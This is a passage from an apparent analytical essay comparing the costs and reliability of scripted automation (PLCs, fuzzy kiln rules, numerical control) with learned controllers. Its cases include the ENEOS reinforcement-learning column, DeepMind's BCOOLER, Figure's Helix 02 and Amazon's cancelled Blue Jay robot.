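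Running a small neural network on a factory computer costs almost nothing, but every call to a language model costs money. The cost per variant is also rarely constant. A change to a long script can break something that used to work, so the hundredth variant may cost much more than the tenth.

### General Motors and the cheaper script

In the late 1960s, the Hydra-matic Division of General Motors (GM) made about two million transmissions a year in Ypsilanti, Michigan. One line, which turned raw castings into finished transmission cases, was 420 feet long and had 58 work stations and 329 cutting tools (Ball, 2015, *The Dawn of the Programmable Logic Controller (PLC)*). Each machine usually had its own relay cabinet, and GM had to rewire many of these cabinets every year for the new car models. There were many variants, and each was expensive.

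Computers could already do the job, but they were expensive. Control Engineering's *How Programmable Logic Controllers Emerged from Industry Needs* reports that in the mid-1960s, companies budgeted about half a million dollars for an industrial computer installation, roughly half of it for programming and debugging. Competition then lowered the price of most installations to about $200,000. Bedford Associates, a small engineering firm in New England, needed around six months to program and debug each one, even though many of its projects were similar.

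In 1968, GM's engineers specified a small "standard machine controller" that had to survive factory conditions, keep its program through a power failure of up to 12 hours, and be easy to program and reprogram. Three companies delivered prototypes in 1969, which were among the first PLCs. Early models sold for $3,500 to $7,000, less than 4 percent of the price of a typical minicomputer installation.

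GM reported early results in May 1970, mainly from the PDP-14, a prototype made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). For every 100 machine inputs, relays had averaged 26 control failures a month, and GM projected 8 with the new controller. Electrical maintenance fell from about 26 hours a month to 13. GM had estimated downtime on one line at $1,600 a minute, so a $7,000 PLC would pay for itself by preventing less than five minutes of stoppage. A plant would therefore have had good reason to buy one even if it never changed its product.

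Ease of programming seems to have decided which PLC GM kept. According to GM, all three prototypes met the specification. But to change the program on the PDP-14, an engineer had to write it in Boolean algebra and send it to DEC with a new memory board, which took about a week. On the 084, from Bedford's new company Modicon, plant staff plugged in a programming unit and keyed in ladder diagrams, which electricians already understood. GM replaced the other two prototypes in 1971 and kept the 084 for more than ten years. Dick Morley, who co-founded Bedford, said that on one machine-tool project the PLC had cut programming from six months to six days.

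Morley's figure comes from the seller. Ball also wrote the *Control Engineering* history, partly from conversations with the people involved, so the two accounts are not independent. In Manufacturing Automation's *Christening the controller*, Morley recalled that early acceptance was "tough" and credited the PLC's success to ladder logic and good hardware. By 1972, factories had installed an estimated 2,000 PLCs, and annual sales passed $1 billion within little more than a decade.

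The PLC's success shows that engineers can reduce the cost of writing rules, and that a market with many variants gives them a strong reason to do so. Manufacturers wanted flexibility, and the PLC provided it through a cheaper kind of script. A forecast of demand for learned control based on the cost of rewiring relays would have set the point at which learning becomes cheaper than writing rules far too low. The PLC's success does not show that learned control would have lost, because no learned controller was competing for this work in 1969.

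### Recording a machinist or programming a machine

Machine tools such as lathes and milling machines are a harder test of the cost model, because a method that looked cheaper lost. Under numerical control, a tape of coded numbers directs the cutting tool. In 1952 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated an early system it had developed for the US Air Force. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published in 1984) describes how badly MIT's engineers underestimated the programming. Someone had to work out the path of the tool's centre, choose points along it, join them with straight segments and convert everything into binary code. Programming a complex part could take weeks. MIT's own economic study found that for some jobs the cost of manual programming cancelled out the savings from the machine.

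The engineers responded by making scripts cheaper to write. In 1955, Arnold Siegel, a graduate student at MIT, devised a system that translated English-like descriptions of a part into a control tape. Douglas Ross and colleagues then developed a more general language called APT, short for Automatically Programmed Tools, with Air Force money and the help of 19 aircraft companies. MIT (1959) said in a broadcast that numerical control had "had its bottleneck" and presented APT as the way past it. APT was still expensive because it needed the largest computers available and its first programmers were professional mathematicians.

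Record-playback avoided most of this work. A machinist made one part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape, and the machine then repeated them. Like a taught robot arm, it was scripted automation. General Electric (GE) demonstrated a system in 1947 that reproduced movements to within a thousandth of an inch, about as accurately as the template-following machines then on sale. It needed no computer or programmers, which made it attractive for small shops with short production runs. Yet GE dropped it and moved to numerical control.

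Noble argues that GE's managers disliked record-playback because it left machinists in charge of the program. The company had lost a bitter strike in 1946, and disputes over piece rates and the pace of work continued for years. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, told Noble that numerical control moved control of the machine to management, and asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?" In Britain, a 1968 study by Erik Christenson, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress, found that machinists kept their pay scale and their control of the process where they programmed the machines themselves. Managers therefore had reason to expect the choice of method to affect their power on the shop floor.

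But Noble's own account contains other explanations. GE's system used motors with feedback both to record and to replay, so their errors added up. At first it could not stop and restart a recording without losing synchronisation, or replay a part faster than the machinist had cut it. Visitors worried about its 200 or so vacuum tubes. GE sold controls only to machine-tool builders, so many of the small shops that might have wanted the system never heard of it. The Air Force, which was paying for much of the development, wanted parts no machinist could cut by hand and programs it could send between factories. Noble answers that machinists could do more than 90 percent of metalworking and that further development could have fixed many of the faults. He may be right, but his evidence about motives comes largely from what a few GE employees recalled some thirty years later.

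Critics also questioned what numerical control did to machinists. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die software company, argued that small job shops had adopted numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. Skilled handwork was profitable for smaller batches, and larger ones justified a machine built for a single part. Kuttner had never seen a shop make the change successfully without an experienced machinist in control. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, agreed that numerical control could make small shops more flexible and thought Noble had overstated its harm to workers. But he rejected Kuttner's claim that about 90 percent of the machines were in job shops. A 1983 survey had found 60 percent of the equipment in plants with more than 100 employees.

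Kuttner's account describes shops in the 1980s, after computer controls had become much cheaper, so it cannot explain what GE decided around 1949. The wish to control labour probably counted against record-playback at GE, but the evidence does not show that it mattered more than the technical faults and the Air Force's requirements.

The cost model leaves out who does the programming and who pays for set-up, and both mattered here. A firm may accept a higher cost per variant to have the people it prefers do the programming. Someone else may also pay the set-up cost, as the US Defense Department did when it underwrote numerical control and required its main aerospace contractors to use it. Firms that paid for it themselves were much slower to adopt it. In 1983, three decades after MIT's demonstration, fewer than 5 percent of the machine tools in use in the United States were numerically controlled.

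### Robots: the arm is the smaller part of the bill

Record-playback survived in robotics, where Noble says it "reigned supreme" until shortly before he wrote. A likely reason is that an experienced worker can demonstrate the sweep of a spray gun far more easily than a programmer can describe it in numbers, so firms let workers record motions when programming them was expensive enough. Its survival is some evidence against the idea that managers would always reject a method that relied on a worker's skill.

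The arm is now a modest part of the cost of a robot installation, down from more than half in the early 1980s. In *Time and Money*, an article about robot prices, Zane Michael of the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman puts a small six-axis arm at $20,000 to $25,000 and integration, which includes safety equipment, tooling and programming, at four to six times that price. The whole installation would then cost $100,000 to $175,000, with the arm accounting for 14 to 20 percent. *Industrial Robot Integration*, a guide from a company that sells integration, puts the arm and its controller at 25 to 35 percent. Both estimates are rules of thumb from the trade, but they agree that the arm accounts for less than half the cost.

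Those figures cover only the first installation, and changing the product later requires more programming. As an illustration, if an engineer took two weeks to reprogram and test the robot for a new part at $100 an hour, each change would cost $8,000, and three would cost about as much as a small arm. A cheaper way to specify the task would reduce this expense much more than a cheaper arm would.

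Learned control can reduce only some of these costs. Learned vision may let the firm do without a fixture that holds each part in place, but the robot still needs a gripper, and people still need protection from it. If programming and fixtures make up a third of the bill, a firm whose controller eliminated both would still pay the other two-thirds.

### AI makes both scripts and learned control cheaper

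AI is now reducing the cost of writing scripts. In April 2026, Siemens, a large maker of industrial controls, launched the Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes PLC code, configures devices and builds operator screens inside the company's engineering software. It checks its work against the project's requirements, revises it, and gives it to an engineer for review. Siemens says the agent completes tasks two to five times faster than manual work and raises engineering efficiency by 50 percent. More than 100 companies in 19 countries tried it before launch. A builder of automotive production lines reported that new engineers learned their way around a project in days instead of weeks, because they could ask the agent things like which blocks of code control a particular station.

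These are a vendor's figures, and Siemens does not explain how it measured them. Their effect on the break-even depends on how much of the work on a variant they cover. If the whole job went five times faster, scripting a variant in the worked example would cost $1,000, the case with a break-even of 300. If only the coding went faster, and coding was half the job, the cost would be $3,000 and the break-even 60. Engineers still have to test the program on the real machine, which takes about as long no matter who or what wrote the code.

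AI can spread quickly among automation engineers while reducing the need for learned controllers on the machines, because the plant still runs on a script. The same thing happened with the PLC and APT, when a new use of computers made written rules cheaper.

AI has also replaced written rules outright. Figure, a California company, builds humanoid robots that have to walk and handle objects at the same time. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a control system with three layers. The top layer interprets language and the scene, the middle layer turns camera images and touch into target joint positions, and the lowest, System 0, keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to its joints 1,000 times a second. Figure says System 0, a single neural network with 10 million parameters, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code. The company trained it to imitate more than 1,000 hours of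 recorded human movement in over 200,000 parallel simulated environments.

A learned controller suits this job partly because the task has so many variants. Lifting an object changes the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach, so every combination of load, posture and movement is in effect a new case. According to Figure, engineers have usually written separate controllers for walking and handling and joined them with rules such as walk, stop, stabilise, reach. The company calls the transitions slow and brittle. A coding agent could write these rules faster, but speed helps most when engineers already know what the rule should be, and they may not know that for a robot carrying a stack of plates across a kitchen.

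One programmer would need about 25 years to write the 109,504 lines, assuming 20 tested lines a day and 220 working days a year. But Figure had already paid for the old code, and it has not said what the recordings, simulations and training cost. Helix 02 therefore shows that a learned controller can take over the work of a large script, but not that the learned version was cheaper.

There is also little evidence about errors. In Figure's main demonstration, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 separate actions and no human help. According to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, Figure published no error rate and did not say how many attempts the video took. The dishes were plastic, so the loss from a dropped plate was close to zero. Candelon and Asséo (2026) argue in *The jagged frontier gets a body* that robots'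 balance has improved much faster than their handling of unfamiliar objects. They expect robots to manage manipulation on assembly lines within three years and general help at home in 10 to 15. Asséo helps sell robots in Europe and so has an interest in the optimistic part of that forecast.

Learned controllers can also be expensive to extend. A robot that learns by imitation may need hundreds of demonstrations for each new skill. At two minutes each, 300 demonstrations take ten hours of an operator's time, before any retraining or testing. Figure's *Helix*, which introduced an earlier version of the system, presents spoken or written instructions as an alternative. The robot would perform a new task on request, without new demonstrations. If that works reliably, adding a variant would cost almost nothing, though the firm would still have to test whether the robot can do the new task safely.

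### Computer vision priced against wages

The most detailed published estimates of the cost of learned systems concern computer vision, software that interprets images. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, asked which visual tasks US businesses could automate for less than they paid people to do them. They identified 420 such tasks in a government database of occupations and surveyed people who knew the work about how accurate a replacement would have to be. They then estimated the cost of building and running a system that good for five years:

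$$C = E + D + T + \sum_{t=0}^{4}\left[\frac{M + KD'}{(1+d)^t} + \frac{R + KT'}{\left[(1+d)(1+m)\right]^t}\right]$$

$E$, $D$ and $T$ are the initial costs of engineering, data and training. $M$ and $R$ are the yearly costs of maintaining and running the system. The owner retrains the system $K$ times a year, and each retraining costs $D'$ for data and $T'$ for computing. The discount rate $d$ is 5 percent, and $m$ represents computing prices that fall by 22 percent a year.

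The simpler model above leaves out the cost of retraining. Camera images change over time, so accuracy declines even if the firm's products stay the same. If the learned controller in the worked example needed $40,000 of retraining over its life, its break-even would rise from 33 variants to 42.

Accuracy is expensive too. In Svanberg and colleagues' formula for data requirements, halving the permitted error rate multiplies the number of examples needed by more than 300. A firm can often reduce the error rate $e$ by spending more on set-up, $F$, but each further improvement costs more than the last.

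Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain. Across the economy, they found that firms could profitably automate tasks accounting for only 23 percent of the wages paid for visual work. An earlier version of the research, *The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor*, identified data as the main development cost and found an advantage only in the very largest companies. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the team predicted a burst of automation where it was already profitable, then a slower phase that would depend on large price cuts or new business models.

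The 23 percent figure reflects costs at the time and assumes that a firm fine-tunes a system for each task. Firms now more often start from a general model that already performs reasonably well. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, lets a firm choose how accurate a system to buy and leave the rest of the work to people. It estimates that automation is worthwhile for about 11 percent of the pay that goes to visual tasks when each firm builds its own system. The two studies model the decision differently, so the lower figure does not mean that computer vision became less attractive between them.

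Most of the savings that Li and colleagues found came from partial automation, where the system handles part of a task and people do the rest. In the version of the worked example where an error costs $500, the break-even is 73 variants. Suppose the learned controller passes its 10,000 least certain decisions to a person, at $1 each, and the person catches 400 of its 500 errors. The firm spends $10,000 to avoid $200,000 in losses, and the break-even falls to about 31 variants. This depends on the controller's uncertainty being a good guide to its errors, because the person never sees the cases where it is confidently wrong.

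Both studies compare the cost of computer vision with wages, not with the cost of scripts, so neither estimates how often a firm would replace a working PLC program, but their results on scale apply more widely. Li and colleagues found that automation becomes worthwhile for many more tasks when one provider develops a system and sells its use to every firm with the same task. If ten firms split the $150,000 set-up cost in the original worked example, each pays $15,000 and the break-even falls from 33 variants to about 3. Sharing works only if the firms' tasks are similar enough for one controller to handle. A vendor can also spread the cost of a standard script over its customers.

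## What learned control replaces: working scripts or human operators

The break-even between a script and a learned controller assumes that engineers can write a working script. For some tasks they have tried and failed, so the alternative to a learned controller is a human operator.

A residual task is one that existing automation leaves to people, which might be setting a valve by hand in a chemical plant or picking a toothbrush out of a bin of mixed goods in a warehouse. People may still do the task because engineers failed to automate it, because nobody tried, or because a person costs less than the engineering. A task stops being residual when someone writes a good enough script for it.

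If learned control is mainly used to automate residual tasks, we would expect firms to adopt it where people do the work and seldom where a script already runs well. A learned controller that replaced a good script would count against this claim. So would a new script that automated a residual task, because it would show that such tasks don't always need learning.

### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The best-documented case is a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Its operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control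 of a chemical plant*, the operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes.

Much of the process was already automated, and the staff had tried to automate these valves too. In *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study by Yokogawa, which supplied the controls, the staff say that neither the ordinary control system nor advanced process control (APC), a group of methods that includes MPC, could control the valves. Changes in the weather kept disturbing the column. Yokogawa (2022) explains that PID works poorly when there are several disturbances at once, and that APC works poorly with rapid vaporisation and large changes in the raw material.

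The idea for the trial came from Yokogawa, which wanted to show that a reinforcement learning algorithm it had developed with a Japanese university could run a real plant. The government subsidised the project. ENEOS's engineers chose the column because it still needed frequent attention, and Yoshiro Sakura, a manager there, told a Yokogawa conference that they did not want to replace PID or APC "where they already work well".

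Work began in August 2020. The team built a simulator of the column, trained a policy on it, and compared the policy's choices with past and current plant data. They retrained the policy if they could not explain its behaviour or if the energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, the policy only recommended valve settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted. On 17 January 2022, it began controlling the column directly, within fixed limits and with the plant's usual alarms and interlocks still active. It ran for 35 days. Operators never took over manually, and all product stayed within specification.

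The operators were nervous at first, and several phoned a manager during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff later pointed out that the AI can work both valves at once, which a person cannot do.

The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS then formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reports 40 percent lower steam use than under manual control, and Control Global reports that the system has now run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

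All of these accounts come from ENEOS, Yokogawa or coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. They include no costs, so outsiders can't tell whether the project would have paid for itself without the subsidy. The 40 percent reduction is also relative only to the steam previously used to hold the liquid level, according to a footnote to the 2023 announcement. If that was, say, a quarter of the column's steam, total consumption fell by 10 percent.

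The accounts also do not compare the policy with a new script. Some of the saving may have come from moving both valves together, which a written program could also do. The staff's failed attempts suggest that a good program would have been hard to write, but the staff have not published what they tried.

The accounts also seem to disagree about upkeep. The 2023 announcement cites as a strength that the same model stayed in use after the plant was changed during a shutdown. The case study describes a new version that started up in April 2022, after a shutdown. These may be different shutdowns, but the disagreement matters because a policy that needs retraining after every overhaul costs much more to own. The staff were also working on another version, which they hoped would hold the level to within 2 percent of its target instead of 5.

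ENEOS's staff said they wanted to use the method in the downstream polymerisation plant, which they expected to be difficult. Control Global's 2026 account still describes a single column.

### Cement kilns: the script that replaced operators

Forty years earlier, cement makers had a similar problem and solved it with rules. A cement kiln is a long rotating furnace that burns ground rock into lumps called clinker. *Kiln Control* (1980), a paper from the Danish equipment maker F.L. Smidth, explains why computers had not replaced kiln operators. Engineers could not directly measure conditions in the hottest part of the kiln, and a change there affected the clinker only after a long delay. The mathematical models were too complex and had "never really been able to take over the responsibilities from the operator".

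F.L. Smidth copied the operators instead. Its engineers wrote down what a skilled operator would do in each situation and used fuzzy logic to turn these rough rules into numbers. The paper's simplified example uses two measurements. Free lime, the lime left uncombined in the clinker, is high when the kiln is too cool. The torque of the motor that turns the kiln tends to rise as the kiln gets hotter. Free lime can be high, OK or low, and torque can be increasing, constant or dropping, which makes nine situations, each with its own correction to the fuel.

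A reading can partly match more than one description. In the example, free lime counts as high to a degree of 0.85 and as OK to a degree of 0.07, while the torque counts as constant to 0.75 and as dropping to 0.08. Each rule applies as strongly as the weaker of its two conditions:

- If free lime is high and torque is constant, add 150 litres of fuel an hour. This rule applies at 0.75 and contributes about 113 litres.
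- If free lime is high and torque is dropping, add 300 litres. This applies at 0.08 and contributes 24 litres.
- If free lime is OK and torque is dropping, add 150 litres. This applies at 0.07 and contributes about 11 litres.

The other six rules contribute nothing, so the computer adds 148 litres an hour. This is scripted automation because people wrote every rule and number.

By 1980 a few kilns had run this way as an experiment. The computer was "certainly not any better" than an experienced operator, the paper admits, but it took over much of the dull routine. That was enough to sell it. *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up*, a later patent, reports that F.L. Smidth had marketed the system since 1980 and that it was running on a considerable number of kilns. At Oregon Portland Cement, Skjøth (1984) describes fuzzy rules that took over the operators' coordinating decisions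 on a kiln producing 1,500 tons a day and made it run more steadily. (That system wasn't purely scripted, since its engineers used linear regression to estimate how the measurements affected each other.)

Learned control came to cement later and, by one account, has since become less common. *High-level control in cement production*, by Schmidt and Geibel, describes a self-adapting controller from 2001 that combined MPC with machine learning. The controller analysed camera images of the flame, predicted free lime and ran a kiln for more than 24 hours with no manual help. Several large suppliers soon sold similar products. Schmidt and Geibel report that many companies have since gone back to fuzzy rules because kilns and mills wear and their fuel and raw materials keep changing. These changes can make a trained model inaccurate, and plants found it impractical to keep retraining.

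Schmidt and Geibel work for KIMA, which has supplied nearly 200 rule-based systems, and they don't say how many companies went back, but their explanation is still plausible. They also cite a mill in Dunkirk that has run on one of these systems since 2009, with nobody on site from Friday afternoon to Monday morning. World Cement's *Bringing the best of both* likewise calls rules based on operators' experience the most robust method for cement, though it recommends combining them with AI. Learned models remain useful for estimating quantities that no instrument can measure continuously, and the rules then act on those estimates.

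So a script may still be able to take over a task that people do because earlier automation failed. In cement, it helped that operators could describe what they did and that matching their performance was good enough. Neither was clearly true at Yokkaichi, where the aim was to use less steam than the operators did and the policy took actions they would not have thought of. Rules based on what those operators did would probably have used as much steam as they did.

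### Cooling: a learned controller against a working script

Large buildings often cool their air with chilled water. A script called the sequence of operations controls which chillers, pumps and cooling towers run and sets their target temperatures. It works, but weather and occupancy vary so much that engineers struggle to write rules that save energy in all conditions. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and Trane, a building controls supplier, tested a learned controller against such scripts in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

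The controller, BCOOLER, makes a decision every five minutes. It reads 50 measurements and generates about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all within fixed limits. Neural networks predict how much energy each combination would use and whether it would break any of 24 conditions, such as a limit on a water temperature. BCOOLER discards the combinations that would probably break a condition, then usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Occasionally it tries a combination whose result is less certain, to learn from it. It retrains every day on the data collected so far.

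The test was unusually careful. BCOOLER and the script controlled each site on alternate days for three months. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy than the script on a university campus and 13 percent less in a building with shops, restaurants and flats, and it kept to the comfort limits about as well. The researchers had tuned the scripts beforehand, so BCOOLER would probably have saved more against an average script.

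This is a counterexample, because a learned controller beat a working script. It did not remove the script, though. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that BCOOLER only chose the targets, which existing controllers carried out, and that it returned control to the scripted sequence of operations whenever it could find no safe action. A building that adopted BCOOLER would have to maintain both it and the script. The survey describes the evidence as two live experiments, not a lasting rollout.

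It also excludes Google's better-known data-centre cooling from its list of confirmed cases, because inclusion requires a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning and not predictive control. Luo and colleagues call their algorithm "similar to the one used" in the data centres, which is some evidence that the data-centre controller used reinforcement learning. The label matters less under the definitions used above for industrial controllers. BCOOLER itself combines fitted predictions with a search that people wrote, much as MPC does.

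The researchers had almost a year of records from each working script, but these made poor training data. Each script had chosen settings so consistently that the networks learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from the other measurements alone. BCOOLER had to gather its own data, at about 300 examples a day, while building managers expected it to match the script within a few weeks. The team also had to agree on 59 limits on BCOOLER's actions with managers who had never before needed to state them so exactly. If a site spends $200,000 a year on electricity for cooling, a saving of 9 to 13 percent is worth $18,000 to $26,000 a year, which has to cover the cost of all this work.

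Some of the saving may not require a learned controller. BCOOLER sometimes reduced total energy use by running the cooling towers harder, because colder water let the chillers work more efficiently. An engineer who noticed this could add it to the script. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) turns this idea into a method for chemical plants. Reinforcement learning adjusts the numbers in an operating recipe that people wrote, and the plant still follows the recipe. The method needs less data than learning a whole controller, and engineers can still read the resulting recipe.

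### Picking mixed items in warehouses

A robot can easily repeat one movement, but a bin of mixed goods looks different every time. The next item might be a box, a soft bag or a bottle lying under something else, and nobody can script a separate motion for each arrangement. People therefore do much of this picking, and it seems well suited to learned control.

Amazon's Blue Jay shows that this isn't enough. Amazon introduced the robot, which had several arms hanging from the ceiling, in October 2025 for its same-day delivery sites, and was testing it at a site in South Carolina. *Amazon Robotics shuts down Blue Jay sortation project* reports that the robot would pick, stow and consolidate items in a single system that could replace three assembly lines. heise online's *Amazon takes packing robot Blue Jay out of service* reports that Amazon described it as "a technology that learns from interactions".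 Amazon also said that advances in AI had cut its development to about a year.

Amazon stopped the Blue Jay warehouse robot project in January 2026 and moved the project's staff to other work, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026). Business News Orange County's *Amazon pulls the plug on 'Blue Jay' warehouse robot* (2026) gives high costs and complexity as reasons, along with a shift to Orbital, a modular system for smaller warehouses. Amazon plans to reuse the underlying technology.

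Amazon does not appear to have published Blue Jay's speed, its error rate or a comparison with human pickers. The learned software may have worked well in a machine that was too expensive to install. One cancelled robot is weak evidence about learned picking in general, but it shows that a firm with a residual task, plenty of money and long experience with robots can still decide that a learned system isn't worth keeping.

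### Process plants in 2025 and 2026

Yokogawa, which developed the ENEOS algorithm, is now selling the approach more widely. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, October 2025) reported that learned controllers were running the core of a gas-cleaning unit at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili plant. These "agents" are reinforcement learning controllers, not language models. The unit uses steam and amine, a liquid that absorbs unwanted gases. As at ENEOS, Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator and introduced them in phases.

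Early results at Fadhili were a 10 to 15 percent cut in amine and steam use, about 5 percent less electricity use, and far fewer manual interventions by operators. The drop in interventions suggests that the controllers took over at least some work operators had been doing. The companies were still evaluating the system, and the report does not specify how the unit ran before, so the controllers may have taken over a residual task, replaced a script, or done some of each.

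In November 2026, Yokogawa announced that AI functions would be standard in CENTUM, its main plant control system (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an automated news summary, adds that the control function uses the ENEOS algorithm and that operators can supervise it from their usual screens, like a PID loop. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. Plants that buy the new version will have learned control, though they may not use it.

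Other firms use learned models only to advise operators. Evonik, a German chemical company, described in November 2026 how its Oxeno business uses learned models at plants in Marl and Antwerp. One application separates 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons, a task much like the one at Yokkaichi. Engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained models that reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. The software recommends how to run the plant, and an operator decides. Steam use per unit of product fell by about 6 percent in the first applications, because the plant could run with smaller safety margins. ENEOS used the same arrangement for six months as a step towards direct control, whereas Evonik uses it in regular operation.

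These plants are still exceptions. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* finds a persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry, perhaps because many of the algorithms need so much data. It predicts that learned policies will more often add to existing control systems than replace them.

### How well the claim holds up

| Case | Task | What did the job before | Length of run | Result | Did use continue? |
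|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | Set two valves | Operators | 35 days, then over four years | 40% less steam for holding the level | Yes |
| Fuzzy kiln control | Correct fuel and airflow | Operators | On sale from 1980 | No better than a skilled operator, less routine work | Yes, on many kilns |
| Self-adapting kiln control | Run a kiln | Not stated | Over 24 hours unaided in 2001 | Ran without manual help | Many firms reportedly returned to rules |
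| BCOOLER | Choose cooling settings | A tuned script | Three months at each of two sites | 9% and 13% less energy | No lasting rollout reported |
| Blue Jay | Pick, stow and consolidate items | Separate assembly lines | Under six months | None published | No |
| Fadhili gas plant | Run a gas-cleaning unit | Not stated | Not stated | 10–15% less amine and steam | Under evaluation in 2025 |
| Evonik Oxeno | Recommend operating conditions | Operators, with wide margins | Not stated | About 6% less steam | Yes, as advice |

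Only the ENEOS column combines a learned policy, direct control and several years of use. Its task was residual, which fits the claim, but it is a single case. The kilns and Blue Jay show that being residual is not enough. Learned control looks most promising where engineers have tried and failed to write rules, where copying the operators would miss savings, and where the equipment changes slowly enough for a trained policy to stay accurate.

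The other half of the claim, that learned control seldom replaces a working script, rests more on reasoning than on data. A good script leaves less room for improvement, a learner can get little from its records, and the owner may have to keep it as a fallback anyway. But BCOOLER did outperform a working script, and Figure says the same of the neural network that replaced more than 100,000 lines of code in its humanoid robot. ENEOS never tested its policy against a working PID loop because its engineers deliberately avoided such loops. Their success shows where they thought learning was worth trying, but it doesn't show where learning would have done worse than the existing control.

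Published cases are a biased sample because companies announce successes and rarely write about trials they abandon. Suppose learned control succeeds in one trial out of five, whatever it replaces. If firms run 50 trials on residual tasks and 10 on tasks with a working script, and publish only the successes, readers will see ten successes on residual tasks and two on scripted ones. Learned control will look five times better suited to residual tasks, even though its success rate is the same on both.

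Even the published results may be too favourable. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) describes one way this happens in heating and cooling. If a new controller heats only a few rooms, for example, warmth from adjacent rooms can make it look more efficient than it is. BCOOLER's trials covered whole cooling plants, which should have avoided this particular error.

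Blue Jay's cancellation became public only because Amazon had publicized the robot's launch a few months earlier. A spokesperson later called it a prototype, but TechBriefly's *Amazon shuts down Blue Jay warehouse robotics project after six months* (2026) points out that the launch material had not made that clear. A chemical plant that switches off a learned controller after disappointing results has no reason to tell anyone. To compare success rates properly, researchers would need a list of trials drawn up before the results were known, and no such list seems to exist.

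## Reliability: average performance, rare failures and limits on authority

A firm cannot determine which controller to buy from average performance alone, even with results from every trial. A learned controller can use less steam than a script in a typical week and still be the worse purchase because of what it does in a rare bad week.

### What "reliable" can mean

Average performance is how well a controller does over all its running time, measured by a quantity such as steam used or parts made. The failure rate is how often it fails to do its job, per hour or per task. The worst case is the most damage that one failure can do. A controller is repeatable if it does the same thing under the same conditions. Its failures are predictable if engineers can say beforehand which conditions will cause them.

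A controller can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose one robot always places a part 3 mm too far left, while another misses by 3 mm in a random direction. Their average error is the same, but an engineer can correct the first robot by moving its target 3 mm to the right. A frozen neural policy can be just as repeatable and still fail unpredictably, for example if nobody knows that glare from one brand of packing tape makes it miss. If a scripted robot fails on every box wider than 40 cm, the firm can put a gauge on the conveyor and send wide boxes to a person. Even if 2 percent of boxes are that wide, this robot may cost the firm less than one that fails on 0.5 percent of boxes, if nobody can identify those boxes in advance.

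The size of rare losses matters too. Suppose a script wastes $200 of energy a day, or $73,000 a year. A learned controller wastes half as much, but about once in five years it ruins equipment worth $150,000, which adds $30,000 to its average yearly cost. The learned controller is still cheaper on average, at $66,500 a year, but in a year when it ruins equipment it costs $186,500, which a small firm might not survive. If the damage actually happens once in three years, the controller's average cost rises to $86,500 a year and the script is cheaper.

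The firm would struggle to find out which figure is right. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on the work of the computer scientist Lui Sha, defines reliability as the probability that a system works as specified for at least a time $t$. With a constant failure rate $\lambda$, that is

$$R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

A controller that averages one accident in five years has an 82 percent chance of a first year without one, compared with 72 percent for a controller that averages one in three years. An accident-free first year is therefore very weak evidence of which controller the firm has bought.

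Testing is less useful for ruling out rarer failures. If a system runs for $3/\lambda$ hours without failing, its owner can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below $\lambda$ per hour, because $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. The 35 days in which ENEOS's operators never took over from the learned controller are thus compatible with a true rate of one takeover every 12 days. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that designers in commercial aviation have to deal with any failure likelier than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a failure is rarer than that would take 3 billion hours without one, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying around the clock. Engineers therefore have to argue from the design, which is far easier when they can read the control rule.

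### From success rates to stops and finished jobs

A robot that makes 600 picks an hour with a 99 percent success rate fails six times an hour. If each failure stops the line, someone has to come every ten minutes. At 99.99 percent, the robot stops about once every 17 hours and gets through 62 percent of eight-hour shifts without stopping.

The two robots differ by only about 1 percent in successful picks, but they need very different amounts of human attention. If clearing a stop takes two minutes, the 99 percent robot needs 12 minutes of a worker's time every hour, so one worker could tend at most five of them. The 99.99 percent robot needs about seven seconds an hour, and a buyer replacing human pickers is paying mostly for that saving in labor.

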